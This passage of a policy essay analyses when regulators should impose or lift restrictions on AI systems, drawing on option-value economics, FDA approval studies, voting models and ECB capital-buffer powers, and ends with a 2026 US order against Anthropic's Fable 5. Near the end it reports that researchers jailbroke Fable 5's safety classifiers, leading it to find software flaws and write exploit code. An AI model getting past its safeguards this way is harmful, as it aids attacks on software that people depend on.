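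(6 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 4)/16 = 19/16, or about 1.19 steps.

The warranted level still averages zero, so the rule is too strict by 1.19 steps on average. With steps of 0.1, that is the excess of about 0.12 found earlier. The rule is never too lax. After four periods it is exactly right in six of the 16 paths and too strict in the other ten.

The excess keeps growing, but more and more slowly. For large *n*, it is roughly √(2*n*/π) steps after *n* periods, or about 0.8 times the square root of *n*. An exact calculation for 100 periods gives about 7.5 steps.

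Mistakes accumulate too, even when the risk never changes. Suppose a body that can only tighten a rule reassesses a constant risk each year, with an independent error anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The rule then stays at the strictest assessment so far, which is too strict by 0.06 on average after four reviews and by 0.08 after nine. More frequent reviews are normally a sensible precaution, but here they make the rule too strict sooner.

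A body that tightens restrictions immediately whenever risk rises is rather short-sighted. If it knew it could never relax them, it would think harder before each tightening.

### Why a body might wait

Economists have studied this sort of caution since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore. If people will learn more about the land's value later, preserving it has an extra value because it keeps the choice open. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment applies related reasoning to companies that cannot recover what they spend, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how the two approaches fit together. Both approaches give a reason to delay an irreversible step, even when its expected benefits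 exceed its costs.

Restricting an AI system and leaving it unrestricted may both be hard to reverse. A two-period example separates the effects of each. A restriction causes society a loss of *c* = 2 per period. An unrestricted system does harm *h* = 10 per period if it is dangerous and none if it is safe. The system is dangerous with probability *p*, and after the first period everyone learns whether it is.

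If the body can lift its restriction, restricting now costs *c* in the first period. In the second period it keeps the restriction only if the system has proved dangerous, at an expected cost of *pc*. If it waits, the expected harm is *ph* in the first period, and it then restricts a dangerous system in the second, again at an expected cost of *pc*. Restricting now is better when

*c* + *pc* < *ph* + *pc*, which means *p* > *c*/*h* = 0.20.

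If the body cannot lift the restriction, restricting now costs 2*c* whatever it learns. The cost of waiting is unchanged, so restricting now is better when

2*c* < *ph* + *pc*, which means *p* > 2*c*/(*h* + *c*) = 0.33.

Some harm continues even after a regulator acts. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a later order cannot recall every copy. Suppose that harm which nobody prevents in the first period continues at the same rate in the second, whatever anyone does. A late restriction is then useless, and waiting has an expected cost of 2*ph*. A body that can lift its restriction should act immediately when

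*c* + *pc* < 2*ph*, which means *p* > *c*/(2*h* − *c*) = 0.11.

For a body that cannot lift it, the condition is 2*c* < 2*ph*, which again gives *p* > *c*/*h* = 0.20.

The table gives the probability of danger above which the body should restrict at once.

| | A later restriction would stop the harm | Unprevented harm continues regardless |
|---|---|---|
| The body can lift its restriction | 0.20 | 0.11 |
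| The body cannot lift its restriction | 0.33 | 0.20 |

In the column where a later restriction would work, a body that cannot lift its restrictions restricts too little when danger is fairly unlikely and too much when it is more likely. If a system is 25% likely to be dangerous, a body that can lift its restriction stops the system at once, with an expected total loss of 2.5. A body that cannot lift it waits, with an expected loss of 3. At 50%, both bodies restrict, but the one that cannot lift its restriction has a 50% chance of keeping a safe system off the market in the second period. Its expected loss is 4, compared with 3 for the other body.

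Lasting harm has the opposite effect, and the two effects cancel exactly in the bottom right of the table. They cancel for any *c* and *h* in this example, because the choice is then between two periods of restriction and two periods of expected harm. The risk of irreversible damage from AI, which people sometimes cite in defense of one-directional authority, is a good reason to restrict early. But a body that can lift its restriction should restrict even earlier, at 11% instead of 20%.

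In practice, someone else, such as a court or legislature, may be able to end the restriction. If there is a 50% chance that someone will lift it from a system that proves safe, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.27. A body that expects a workable way to end mistaken restrictions can therefore act on weaker evidence.

The legal power to lift a restriction is also of little use to a body that learns nothing while the restriction is in force. The OECD points out that the value of delaying an irreversible decision depends on both uncertainty and an opportunity to gather new information. If the only way to find out whether a system is dangerous is to let people use it, a body that restricts it now will know no more in the next period. Its threshold is therefore 0.33, even if it has full legal power to lift the restriction. Testing under controlled conditions would bring the threshold back towards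 0.20.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows the same opposing effects with a pollution policy that costs $2 billion. Its estimated benefits are $2.5 billion, so an ordinary comparison favours adopting it. But in ten years each ton of pollution may turn out to do 50% more or 50% less damage than now estimated. If society can't recover the policy's cost, waiting to find out is worth $87 million more than adopting the policy now.

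If society could instead recover 90% of the cost by reversing the policy after ten years, adopting it now would be better by $98 million. Adopting it now would also be better, by $162 million, if the policy were irreversible but the pollution disappeared half as fast. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the power to reverse a policy can change whether society should act at all.

### Who gets the blame

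The reasoning so far applies to a body that cares only about society's losses. But officials also fear blame, and they are blamed more readily for visible harms than for lost benefits. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market foundation, argues that this fear makes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) too strict, and that the patients who die because it failed to approve a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard".

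The bias can also make officials too lenient, depending on who can complain. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models a regulator that must choose whether to be tough or generous to a company without knowing the company's costs. More able regulators receive more accurate information. The company knows its costs and threatens to publicise the mistake if the regulator is tough when costs are high, but it stays silent about mistakes in its favour.

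Less able regulators can therefore hide their mistakes by being generous. They are not always generous, because observers would then take any tough decision as proof of ability, which would give less able regulators a reason to be tough again. But they are generous more often than the facts justify, and this bias grows as regulators care more about their reputations.

Leaver tested the theory on the American state commissions that regulate electricity companies. Commissioners with longer terms have less reason to worry about what a future employer thinks, so the theory predicts that they will be more willing to review prices when companies' costs are falling. A rival theory, in which companies bribe regulators and find it cheaper to bribe those with long terms, predicts the opposite. Moving from five-year to six-year terms was associated with a rise of about six percentage points in the chance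 of a review in a given year, and about twelve points where operating costs were lowest. The extra year was also associated with savings of roughly $20 a year per household. These results fit Leaver's theory better than the bribery theory, although they don't measure officials' fear of criticism directly.

Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, reaches a similar conclusion about agencies that rely on complaints to find their mistakes. People complain when they are wrongly refused a benefit but not when they are wrongly given one, so an official who wants to avoid an investigation is tempted to give people what they ask for. To counter this, an agency may ignore some justified complaints, check more of the cases that nobody has complained about, and take longer over decisions so that officials are more certain of them. These measures make officials more willing to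 refuse, but they also make the agency slow and unresponsive.

A developer facing a stop order is much like Leaver's electricity company, because it knows its own system and can publicise a mistaken restriction. If complaints lead an official to give a restriction's harms twice the weight they have for society, the threshold for a body that cannot lift the restriction rises from 0.33 to 0.57. But once a system has hurt people, the victims and the press are also watching, and an official may fear being blamed if the system returns. These pressures affect officials whatever their legal powers, including bank regulators accused of inaction.

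### What drug approval shows

The FDA can approve a drug it previously rejected, so its record is evidence about blame and delay, not about a legal ban on loosening restrictions. Much of the debate concerns a statistical threshold that is meant to limit an ineffective drug's chance of passing a standard trial to 2.5%.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what the threshold should be if regulators weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. They used data on the death and illness each disease causes. The best threshold was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for hypertensive heart disease, but only 1.2% for prostate cancer. The published version (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to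 1.5% for prostate cancer.

FEE praises the 2015 paper while arguing that the FDA is far too conservative. But Montazerhodjat and Lo call general criticism in either direction "uninformed and vacuous" unless the critic specifies the burden of the disease. Fear of blame alone also doesn't explain their results very well. Officials who feared only the blame for bad drugs would be too strict about every disease, whereas the standard threshold is too strict for some and slightly too lax for others. Applying one threshold to very different diseases would produce that pattern even if officials had no fear of blame.

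The size of the error is also uncertain. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Tool to Make FDA Drug Approval Practices Transparent* describes a model by Bravo, Corcoran and Long that gives thresholds of 6.3% for HIV drugs, 4.6% for breast cancer and 2.3% for high blood pressure. An earlier analysis suggested 17.6% for breast cancer. Bravo and her colleagues think their figure differs because they included longer-term effects, such as the time an effective drug takes to replace an ineffective one.

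In their model, the faster an ineffective drug leaves the market, the more lenient the initial approval can be. Similarly, in the two-period example, the power to lift a restriction made it worth restricting on weaker evidence. The FDA is also more flexible than its standard threshold suggests. About a tenth of the trials behind drugs it approved between 2005 and 2012 did not assign patients to treatments at random, contrary to its guidance.

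Evidence on the speed of approval points more clearly towards excessive caution. Under a law that Congress first passed in 1992, drug companies pay fees to fund faster reviews. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. Philipson and Sun give a narrower margin in dollars, with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

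Critics reply that the data behind these estimates understate the harm from withdrawn drugs, especially Vioxx, a painkiller later found to cause heart attacks. But a withdrawal does not prove that the approval was a mistake. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* recounts Carpenter and Ting's argument that the FDA may have acted properly in approving a drug if nobody could have detected the side effect beforehand.

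Even if reviews used to be too slow, the standard for approval may have been about right. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a research review, warns that findings about review speed do not necessarily apply to whether the FDA approves a drug. Ten of the studies it covers mainly measured review speed, and far fewer looked at approvals and rejections.

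*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an article arguing that delay kills patients, cites Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of a 1962 law requiring drug companies to prove that their products work. Peltzman found that the law greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety. If he was right, the strict requirement did harm, but Congress imposed it, so the finding does not establish that FDA officials were too strict because they feared blame.

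### Bargaining over a permanent restriction

Many restrictions need several parties' agreement, and a party may oppose a permanent restriction that it would welcome as a temporary one. For example, a government that would gain 5 units of benefit from an AI restriction this year, but lose 1 unit in each of the following ten years, should accept a one-year version and reject a permanent one.

Dziuda and Loeper analyse this problem in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2011), for parties whose preferences change over time. In their basic model, two parties choose between two policies in every period. The existing policy continues unless both agree to change it, so each period's policy is the default for the next. Each party votes partly on what it prefers now and partly on which default it wants the next time they disagree.

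In one of their examples, the parties' real preferences differ in 34% of periods, but they vote differently in 77%. The gap is so large because disagreement reinforces itself. When each party expects more disagreement, the default matters more, so both defend their preferred default more stubbornly. In Dziuda and Loeper's 2016 published version, sufficiently patient parties can reach complete gridlock even if their preferences are almost the same.

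The effect can defeat a rule designed to favour restriction. Another of Dziuda and Loeper's examples has three voters. If one of the two policies is a restriction, two votes can impose it, but lifting it takes all three. The middle voter leans against the restriction on average but favours it in about 31% of periods.

Under simple majority rule in both directions, the restriction would be absent 69% of the time in the long run. Making it harder to lift would reduce this to 55% if the voters considered only the present, but raise it to 99.96% if they looked ahead. The middle voter would then almost never agree to the restriction, because the voter who most favors it could later veto its removal. That voter would refuse to lift an existing restriction even in some periods when lifting it would suit everyone, because it would be hard to bring back.

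The example depends on particular numbers and on voters who give considerable weight to the future. It also does not apply to an overseer that can already impose restrictions without anyone's agreement. In that case, the bargaining happens earlier, when legislators or companies decide whether to create the power and how far it should reach. They may refuse to create it, or may define it so narrowly that it rarely applies. But they do not always refuse; Congress adopted the ban on loosening appliance standards.

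An expiry date can make agreement easier because it stops today's concession from becoming the permanent default. Dziuda and Loeper favour automatic expiry clauses for this reason, whereas the usual argument is that such clauses force officials to review the evidence. Under the draft AI treaty, either the United States or China could block a higher cap on training, so each has a reason to hold out for a generous cap at the start.

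### Telling the explanations apart

A regulator with few restrictions in force may be waiting for better evidence, avoiding complaints or facing little danger. Telling these apart requires an independent measure of the risk as well as a count of the restrictions.

The best evidence would come from a reform that gave an existing body the power to lift its own restrictions. If restrictions had accumulated, the body would start removing old ones. If it had been holding back from new restrictions because it could not undo them, it would impose them more often and on weaker evidence. If officials mainly feared blame, the reform would change little in either respect.

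Researchers could also check how many restricted systems later prove dangerous. Suppose that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally common in the two-period example, and that a later restriction would stop the harm. Of the systems restricted at once, 60% will prove dangerous if the body can lift restrictions and 67% if it cannot, because a body that cannot lift them demands stronger evidence first. A body that was only waiting for stronger evidence should also act promptly once the danger becomes clear, whereas an official who fears the developer's complaints may still hesitate.

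If officials act mainly to avoid blame, their decisions should change with the audience even when the law and the risk stay the same. One way to test this is Leaver's comparison of commissioners' terms. Another is to publish regular estimates of what people lose because of a restriction and see whether officials then lift restrictions sooner.

If parties objected to a restriction because it was permanent, their objection would be visible before any restriction existed. They would agree that the present danger justified a restriction, but they would reject a permanent version and accept the same text with an expiry date. If they rejected both versions, the more likely cause would be a disagreement about the danger itself or the restriction's immediate burden.

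## Financial regulators' buffer powers

For more than a decade, the European Central Bank (ECB) has had a top-up power over bank capital buffers, with which it can tighten requirements but not relax them. Bank regulators have also tried almost the opposite design in the countercyclical capital buffer, which one authority can both raise and cut, and cuts take effect much faster than increases.

Both designs belong to macroprudential policy, which aims to protect the whole financial system as well as individual banks. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors do. Regulators set capital buffers as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total of the bank's loans and investments in which riskier ones count for more. A bank that uses its buffers can keep lending but faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

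### How the European Central Bank tightens a buffer

The ECB's power comes from Article 5 of the Single Supervisory Mechanism Regulation, a 2013 law that made the ECB a bank supervisor (quoted in the ECB's *Recitals and Quotes from the SSM Regulation and Framework Regulation*). National authorities set buffers first, and the ECB may then apply higher ones "if deemed necessary". It can also tighten other measures in EU law, such as rules that make mortgages count as riskier. It has no power over caps on how much a household may borrow relative to its income, because those caps come from national law, as Schammo explains in *Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision* (2019).

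The ECB must notify the national authority ten working days before it decides. An authority that objects has five working days to give its reasons in writing. The ECB must "duly consider" those reasons and take account of the country's economy and financial system, but it may then go ahead.

In 2018 Yves Mersch, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, suggested that only a national authority could start this procedure. Schammo rejects that reading, which contradicts the ECB's own rules. One of those rules, reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation as *Article 105 Exchange of information and cooperation* (2014), lets the ECB act on its own initiative or on a national authority's proposal. Another lets the ECB set a buffer where the national authority has set none (Better Regulation, 2014).

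A national authority that plans to tighten a buffer must also notify the ECB ten working days ahead and consider any objection, but the ECB cannot stop it. If Belgium wants a buffer of 1% and the ECB thinks 0.5% is enough, Belgian banks must hold 1%. They must also hold 1% if the ECB wants 1% and Belgium thinks 0.5% is enough. Schammo describes this as perhaps "a sort of 'action bias'", since the rules favour whichever body wants to act.

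The ECB expects national authorities to respond early to conditions in their own countries, and it sees its own power as a backstop for when their measures are inadequate or late. Schammo adds that national authorities answer to their own governments and public, so they have little reason to consider the damage that a lax decision could do abroad. The ECB should also find it easier than they would to resist pressure from a country's banks.

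These reasons concern national authorities that are too lax, but an authority can also be too strict. Eurofi's *Macroprudential framework review* (2026), which summarises a panel of officials and bankers, reports a dispute about commercial property. An industry speaker saw no clear reason why three special buffers and five countries' minimum risk weights were still in place. A regulator replied that some countries had not yet resolved their property problems. The ECB could not have relaxed these measures even if it had agreed with the banks.

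### Symptom and motive

The ECB received its top-up power amid fears that inaction bias would stop national authorities from raising buffers, because higher buffers can make loans harder to get just before an election. Schammo accepts that an authority may sometimes be right to wait for better information.

However, some of the uncertainty is about the tools themselves, and an authority that never uses a buffer will not learn how well it works. This is a reason to start with a small buffer and adjust it.

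Schammo's main criticism is that the ECB's power makes up for national inaction without changing the reasons for it. Suppose a national authority leaves its buffer at zero because banks and ministers oppose an increase. The ECB can impose the increase itself, but the authority will face the same opposition next time. The authority also loses nothing when the ECB steps in, because under Article 5(2) the ECB imposes its requirement directly on the banks and the national authority keeps all its powers.

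In the supervision of individual banks, by contrast, the ECB can take over responsibility for a smaller bank from its national supervisor if this is necessary to ensure consistently high standards. A national supervisor that wants to keep that responsibility therefore has a reason to do its job properly.

The top-up power could tempt national authorities to leave unpopular decisions to the ECB. In the earlier model, this kind of reliance could make having an overseer worse than having none. Schammo finds the argument less persuasive for buffers because national authorities remain primarily responsible for them. It would be much stronger if the ECB had the main responsibility and national authorities only shared the power.

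Other measures address the motive more directly. The economist Charles Goodhart has proposed a set of indicators that, once triggered, would oblige an authority to use its tools or explain publicly why it need not. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU, cannot compel authorities to follow its recommendations, but it already requires them to justify any inaction.

The ECB might also hesitate. Its Governing Council includes the heads of the euro area's national central banks, and national representatives form a majority on the Supervisory Board, which normally prepares supervisory decisions. But for top-ups, the ECB's procedural rules let the Governing Council ask the Board for a proposal and proceed without one if the Board doesn't submit it. This removes one source of delay, although the council's members still have to agree.

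### A power in reserve

In the subtitle of *The European Central Bank as a Macro-Prudential Authority*, McPhilemy asks whether the ECB would prove to be "A Dog that Won't Bark". In 2019 Schammo wrote that nobody yet had practical experience of how Article 5(2) worked, and there is no sign that the ECB has formally used it since.

A power can have effects even when it isn't used. In 2016 the ECB set a minimum buffer for "other systemically important institutions", meaning banks whose failure would seriously damage a country's economy or the EU's. The minimum rises with the bank's importance. The ECB compares national proposals with this minimum, so an authority that proposes less knows that the ECB may object and could impose the difference. National authorities still make the decisions, but the ECB obtained a common minimum without formally imposing a buffer on any bank.

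The floor is probably the clearest result of informal pressure, but its effect is hard to measure because some authorities would have chosen buffers above it anyway. The floor also did not make national policies uniform. In its advice on reforming the rules, the ECB (2022) still worried about unjustified differences between countries' buffers for these banks and asked for EU-wide guidelines on setting them.

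The lack of formal top-ups is therefore hard to interpret. National authorities may have set adequate buffers on their own, or raised them after a private conversation with the ECB. Or the ECB may have seen buffers that were too low and done nothing.

### Whether the ECB can withdraw its own top-up

Article 5 does not explain how a top-up ends, and the best clue is in Article 9. Under Article 9, the ECB counts as the relevant national authority when it uses its top-up power, and it has that authority's powers and obligations under EU law unless the regulation provides otherwise. A national authority can lower a countercyclical buffer that it has set, so the ECB can presumably lower its own top-up, as far as the national rate. This reading is untested because there has been no formal top-up.

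If it is right, the ECB is like the overseer in the first example that could change the number of days of safety testing it had set. The ECB could end its own restrictions, so they would not accumulate for lack of that power.

Two layers of authority can still delay relief, because banks get full relief only after both authorities act. Suppose a national authority sets a buffer of 0.5% and the ECB raises it to 1%. If a recession begins and the national authority cuts its own figure to zero, banks must still hold 1% until the ECB withdraws its top-up. If the ECB moves first, they must hold 0.5% until the national authority acts.

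The ECB could also use its power to resist a national cut. If a country lowered its buffer from 1% to zero and the ECB thought this was too early, it could impose 1% itself, although banks would normally get up to a year's notice of the increase. An authority with the power to tighten can therefore reverse another authority's decision to relax, after a delay.

### A buffer that authorities are meant to cut

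Authorities raise the countercyclical capital buffer when credit is growing too fast and cut it when a downturn comes. Schammo points out that inaction can also mean failing to cut a buffer in a downturn, which may make banks less willing to lend.

Under EU law, each national authority reviews its buffer rate every quarter. It normally sets the rate between 0% and 2.5%, in steps of 0.25 percentage points, but may go higher if the risks warrant it. Banks usually get the maximum 12 months' notice of an increase, though authorities can give less in exceptional circumstances. A cut can take effect immediately. When an authority cuts the rate, it must also announce how long it expects to go without raising it again. This guidance isn't binding, but it helps banks plan.

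Take a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €12 billion of capital. Its requirements add up to 12%, including a countercyclical buffer of 1%, so the buffer accounts for €1 billion and the bank has nothing to spare. A recession then costs it €600 million, which leaves €11.4 billion of capital. With requirements of 12%, that capital supports

11.4/0.12 = €95 billion of risk-weighted assets.

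To stay above its buffers without raising new capital, the bank would have to shed €5 billion of risk-weighted assets, for instance by refusing to renew loans. Many banks doing this at once would deepen the recession. If the authority cuts the buffer to zero, requirements fall to 11% and the same capital supports

11.4/0.11 = €103.6 billion.

The bank can now absorb its loss and still add €3.6 billion of risk-weighted assets.

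The same arithmetic explains the long notice for increases. Suppose that, some years later, the bank again has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, with €11 billion of capital and requirements of 11%. The authority wants to restore the 1% buffer, so the bank needs another €1 billion of capital. If it earns €1.5 billion a year, it can build up that amount within 12 months by keeping two-thirds of its profit. If it had to comply overnight and could not sell new shares, it would have to shrink its risk-weighted assets to €91.7 billion. A hasty increase could therefore cause the credit squeeze that the buffer is meant to prevent.

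### What happened in March 2020

On 11 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee cut the UK countercyclical capital buffer rate from 1% to 0% with immediate effect. Banks had been preparing for a rise to 2% in December. The committee expected to keep the rate at 0% for at least 12 months. Increases normally take effect a year after they are announced, so banks could plan on a 0% rate until at least March 2022.

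The Bank of England estimated that the cut would give banks the capacity for up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, but banks remained free to lend less.

The committee had removed the 1% buffer in a day, but banks did not have to hold it again for 33 months. In December 2021 the committee announced a return to 1%, which took effect a year later, and the rate reached 2% in July 2023.

Sweden cut its buffer rate from 2.5% to 0% in the same week as the UK. Italy and Spain had rates of 0% when the pandemic began, so they had nothing to cut. A buffer can provide relief in bad times only if somebody raised it beforehand, so the power to loosen is of little use to an authority that was too lax in good times.

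The ECB could relax some of its own requirements for the banks it supervised, but it could not cut a national countercyclical buffer. It publicly supported national authorities' cuts, and in April it estimated that their measures would free more than €20 billion of capital. If an authority had refused to cut its buffer, the ECB could only have tried to persuade it.

### Why banks did not use all their buffers

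In its 2022 advice, the ECB credits macroprudential relief with helping to keep financial services stable during the pandemic. It also credits government spending, monetary policy and the capital banks had built up since the previous crisis. Because these factors operated at the same time, total lending figures cannot show the separate effect of the buffer cuts.

Comparisons between banks are more informative. *Countercyclical Capital Buffers and Credit Supply* (Dursun-de Neef, Schandlbauer and Wittig, 2023) found that the releases increased bank lending. That supports the reasoning behind the buffer, but governments were also guaranteeing many loans, so a release might achieve less in a recession without guarantees.

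Releasing a buffer is different from leaving it in place and telling banks they may use it. *Caution: Do Not Cross!* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2022) uses detailed euro area loan records to study banks that had little capital above their buffers. During the pandemic these banks cut lending relative to other banks, even though regulators intended the buffers to be available in a crisis. Their business customers could not fully replace the credit elsewhere, and employment at those firms fell. State loan guarantees softened the effect.

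A bank may avoid using its buffer because investors may take it as a sign of trouble. A bank that falls below its buffer requirements may also have to cancel interest payments on certain bonds that count as capital. The ECB wants to strengthen the design of these bonds to reduce the stigma of using buffers. A banker on the Eurofi panel also blamed unpredictable market reactions for banks' reluctance. When an authority cuts the buffer requirement, the bank can use the same capital without falling below the requirement.

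Permission may have little effect if using it looks bad or if companies expect the authority to withdraw it soon. A bank has less reason to make a five-year loan if it may have to rebuild its buffer in six months, so guidance on how long a cut in the requirement will last helps with the second problem.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

The pandemic persuaded many regulators that too little of banks' capital was in buffers that regulators could release. The ECB's 2022 advice considered three ways to create more releasable capital but did not choose among them. Authorities could keep the countercyclical buffer above zero in normal times, make part of a currently fixed buffer releasable, or set a standard minimum rate for another releasable buffer. The ECB also wanted authorities to be able to change the countercyclical rate more than once a quarter, and to give shorter notice of increases where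 circumstances justified it.

In the same advice, the ECB addressed the renewal problem that arose with time-limited orders. Article 458 of the EU's bank capital rules lets countries take certain extra measures, but extending one requires a full assessment by several EU bodies. The ECB proposed letting an extension proceed unless somebody objected. It also wanted countries to be able to use the article when a risk remained high, not only when it had increased.

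In December 2025 the ECB's Governing Council endorsed simplifying the buffers into two. The ECB's *Simplification of the European prudential regulatory, supervisory and reporting framework* (2025) proposes a releasable buffer that would merge the countercyclical buffer with the systemic risk buffer, which covers risks that other buffers miss. A second, non-releasable buffer would combine the buffer that every bank must hold with the extra amount for systemically important banks. National authorities would still make the main decisions, and the ECB would keep its top-up power.

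The proposal would also have the Governing Council assess the overall level of capital requirements, looking for duplicated requirements as well as risks that nobody had covered. The ECB could add a requirement if it found a gap, but it would still have no legal power to lower national buffers, so it would have to persuade a country to reduce one that duplicated another. The ECB leaves open how authorities would act on the Governing Council's findings.

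According to the report, some data requirements outlive their purpose. Banks have to supply data to many authorities, which rarely end an existing collection. The authorities often have a clear process for starting one, but their procedures for checking whether they still need it are weak or missing. The ECB recommends regularly reviewing whether each requirement is still relevant. These authorities can generally drop their own data requests, so requirements accumulate more because of habit and poor procedure than because of a legal ban on loosening them.

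As of December 2026, the European Commission planned to propose legislation in the first quarter of 2027 that would reduce the number of buffers and make countries' methods more consistent. It also wanted authorities to coordinate more closely while keeping their discretion.

Banks and regulators disagree about how far to centralise buffer decisions. On the Eurofi panel, an industry representative suggested that domestic politics might drive some national decisions, and preferred that more be made at EU level. A regulator answered that Italy and Germany have different kinds of businesses and could not sensibly make the same choices. Another official accepted that political pressure explains some of the differences between countries, but favoured shared methods over a single EU decision-maker. Centralising decisions would at least let one body correct both errors, but that body might not understand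 either country well enough.

In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the UK banking system's overall capital requirements from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. Its reasons included a fall in the average riskiness of banks' assets and the reduced importance of some banks to the financial system. It kept the countercyclical rate at 2%, roughly the level it regards as normal, and planned further work on making buffers easier to use. A body with both powers could thus lower its long-term benchmark and still keep the buffer it would need in the next downturn.

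### What carries over to AI

The speed with which authorities cut a countercyclical buffer is a poor argument for lifting AI restrictions quickly. Authorities cut the buffer when danger arrives, because banks need the capital then, whereas they would normally lift a stop order on an AI system once the danger has passed or turned out to be small. A regulator that copied the banking timetable would return a dangerous model to use just as it started causing harm.

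The slow phase-in of increases in bank capital buffers is also a poor model for AI restrictions. Banks need time to build up capital, and a sudden demand for it can damage the economy. But a developer can often switch off access to a model within hours, and a year's notice would defeat the purpose of an emergency order. Advance notice is better suited to lasting duties that take time to meet, such as building a testing laboratory or hiring independent auditors.

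A few cases may be closer parallels to capital buffers. Suppose a government limits access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and a wave of cyberattacks then begins. Temporary access might help hospitals and power companies repair their systems. The government would be relaxing the restriction because of the emergency, as regulators do with a capital buffer. But attackers might also obtain the model once access is widened, whereas a bank's capital cannot be used to attack the financial system in the same way.

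The ECB's floor for important banks is easier to copy. An AI overseer with a top-up power could publish the minimum tests it expects before a release. National regulators and developers would then know roughly when it might intervene, and some would adjust in advance. The overseer would need to review this minimum and lower it where appropriate, because it can become outdated even if the overseer never issues a formal order.

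When two bodies have restricted the same system, they also need to coordinate lifting their restrictions. A national regulator may accept that a developer has repaired a model while an overseer's separate restriction remains in force. As with the layered capital buffers, lifting only one restriction may leave the developer no better off.

The largest difference is that buffers are numbers. An authority that is unsure whether the right rate is 1% or 2% can choose 1.5%. If both are equally likely to be right and the loss is the square of the error in percentage points, choosing 1.5% has an expected loss of 0.25. Choosing 1% or 2% has an expected loss of 0.5, because either has a half chance of being wrong by a full point. The authority can then move the rate by a quarter of a point as evidence comes in.

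Many AI restrictions offer no such middle position. A model's weights are either public or not, and a full shutdown stops every use of the system. A mistaken restriction may therefore do far more harm than a buffer that is slightly too high. The comparison with banking works best for AI rules that can be adjusted by degrees, such as caps on training computation and the number of days set aside for testing. Even then, the units may be misleading, because halving a computation cap need not halve the danger, whereas a 1% buffer always requires twice as much capital as a 0.5% one.

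Bank regulators have decades of data on credit, house prices and past crises, so they can check whether an indicator rose before those crises. Even so, the right buffer is not obvious. Schammo cites Goodhart's view that financial stability has no generally accepted measure, and the ECB wants authorities to rely less on the standard indicator, which compares credit with the size of the economy. AI regulators have a much shorter record, and it covers systems that soon become obsolete. A two-year-old test result may reveal little about a new model, or about the old one if its developer has since changed the safeguards.

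## AI systems that were restricted, and how the restrictions ended

There are a few recorded cases of governments restricting AI systems, all since 2023 and mostly under laws on exports, privacy, online content and vehicles. In nearly all of them, the body that restricted the system could also let it return, though often it had no set procedure for doing so. These cases therefore show how restrictions end when somebody has the power to end them.

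### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous.

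Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies raised concerns. A source close to Anthropic said to Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

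Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they telephoned to say that the company had 90 minutes to take both models down. The demand became a legal order when a letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as applying "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

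The government has not published the letter, but it did give Anthropic a legal basis for it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two powers, one over emerging technologies and one over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm considers it novel to treat online access to a model as an export, because the Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

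The Commerce Department could impose the restriction without other departments' consent. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export control bureau, told a House committee that letters imposing such restrictions do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Those departments do review export licence applications, so if Anthropic had applied for a licence to get its models back, the application could have faced more reviewers than the restriction did.

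### Whether the jailbreak justified it

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, called the jailbreak narrow. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over findings like this would halt nearly all new releases.

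Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Three models less capable than Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask.

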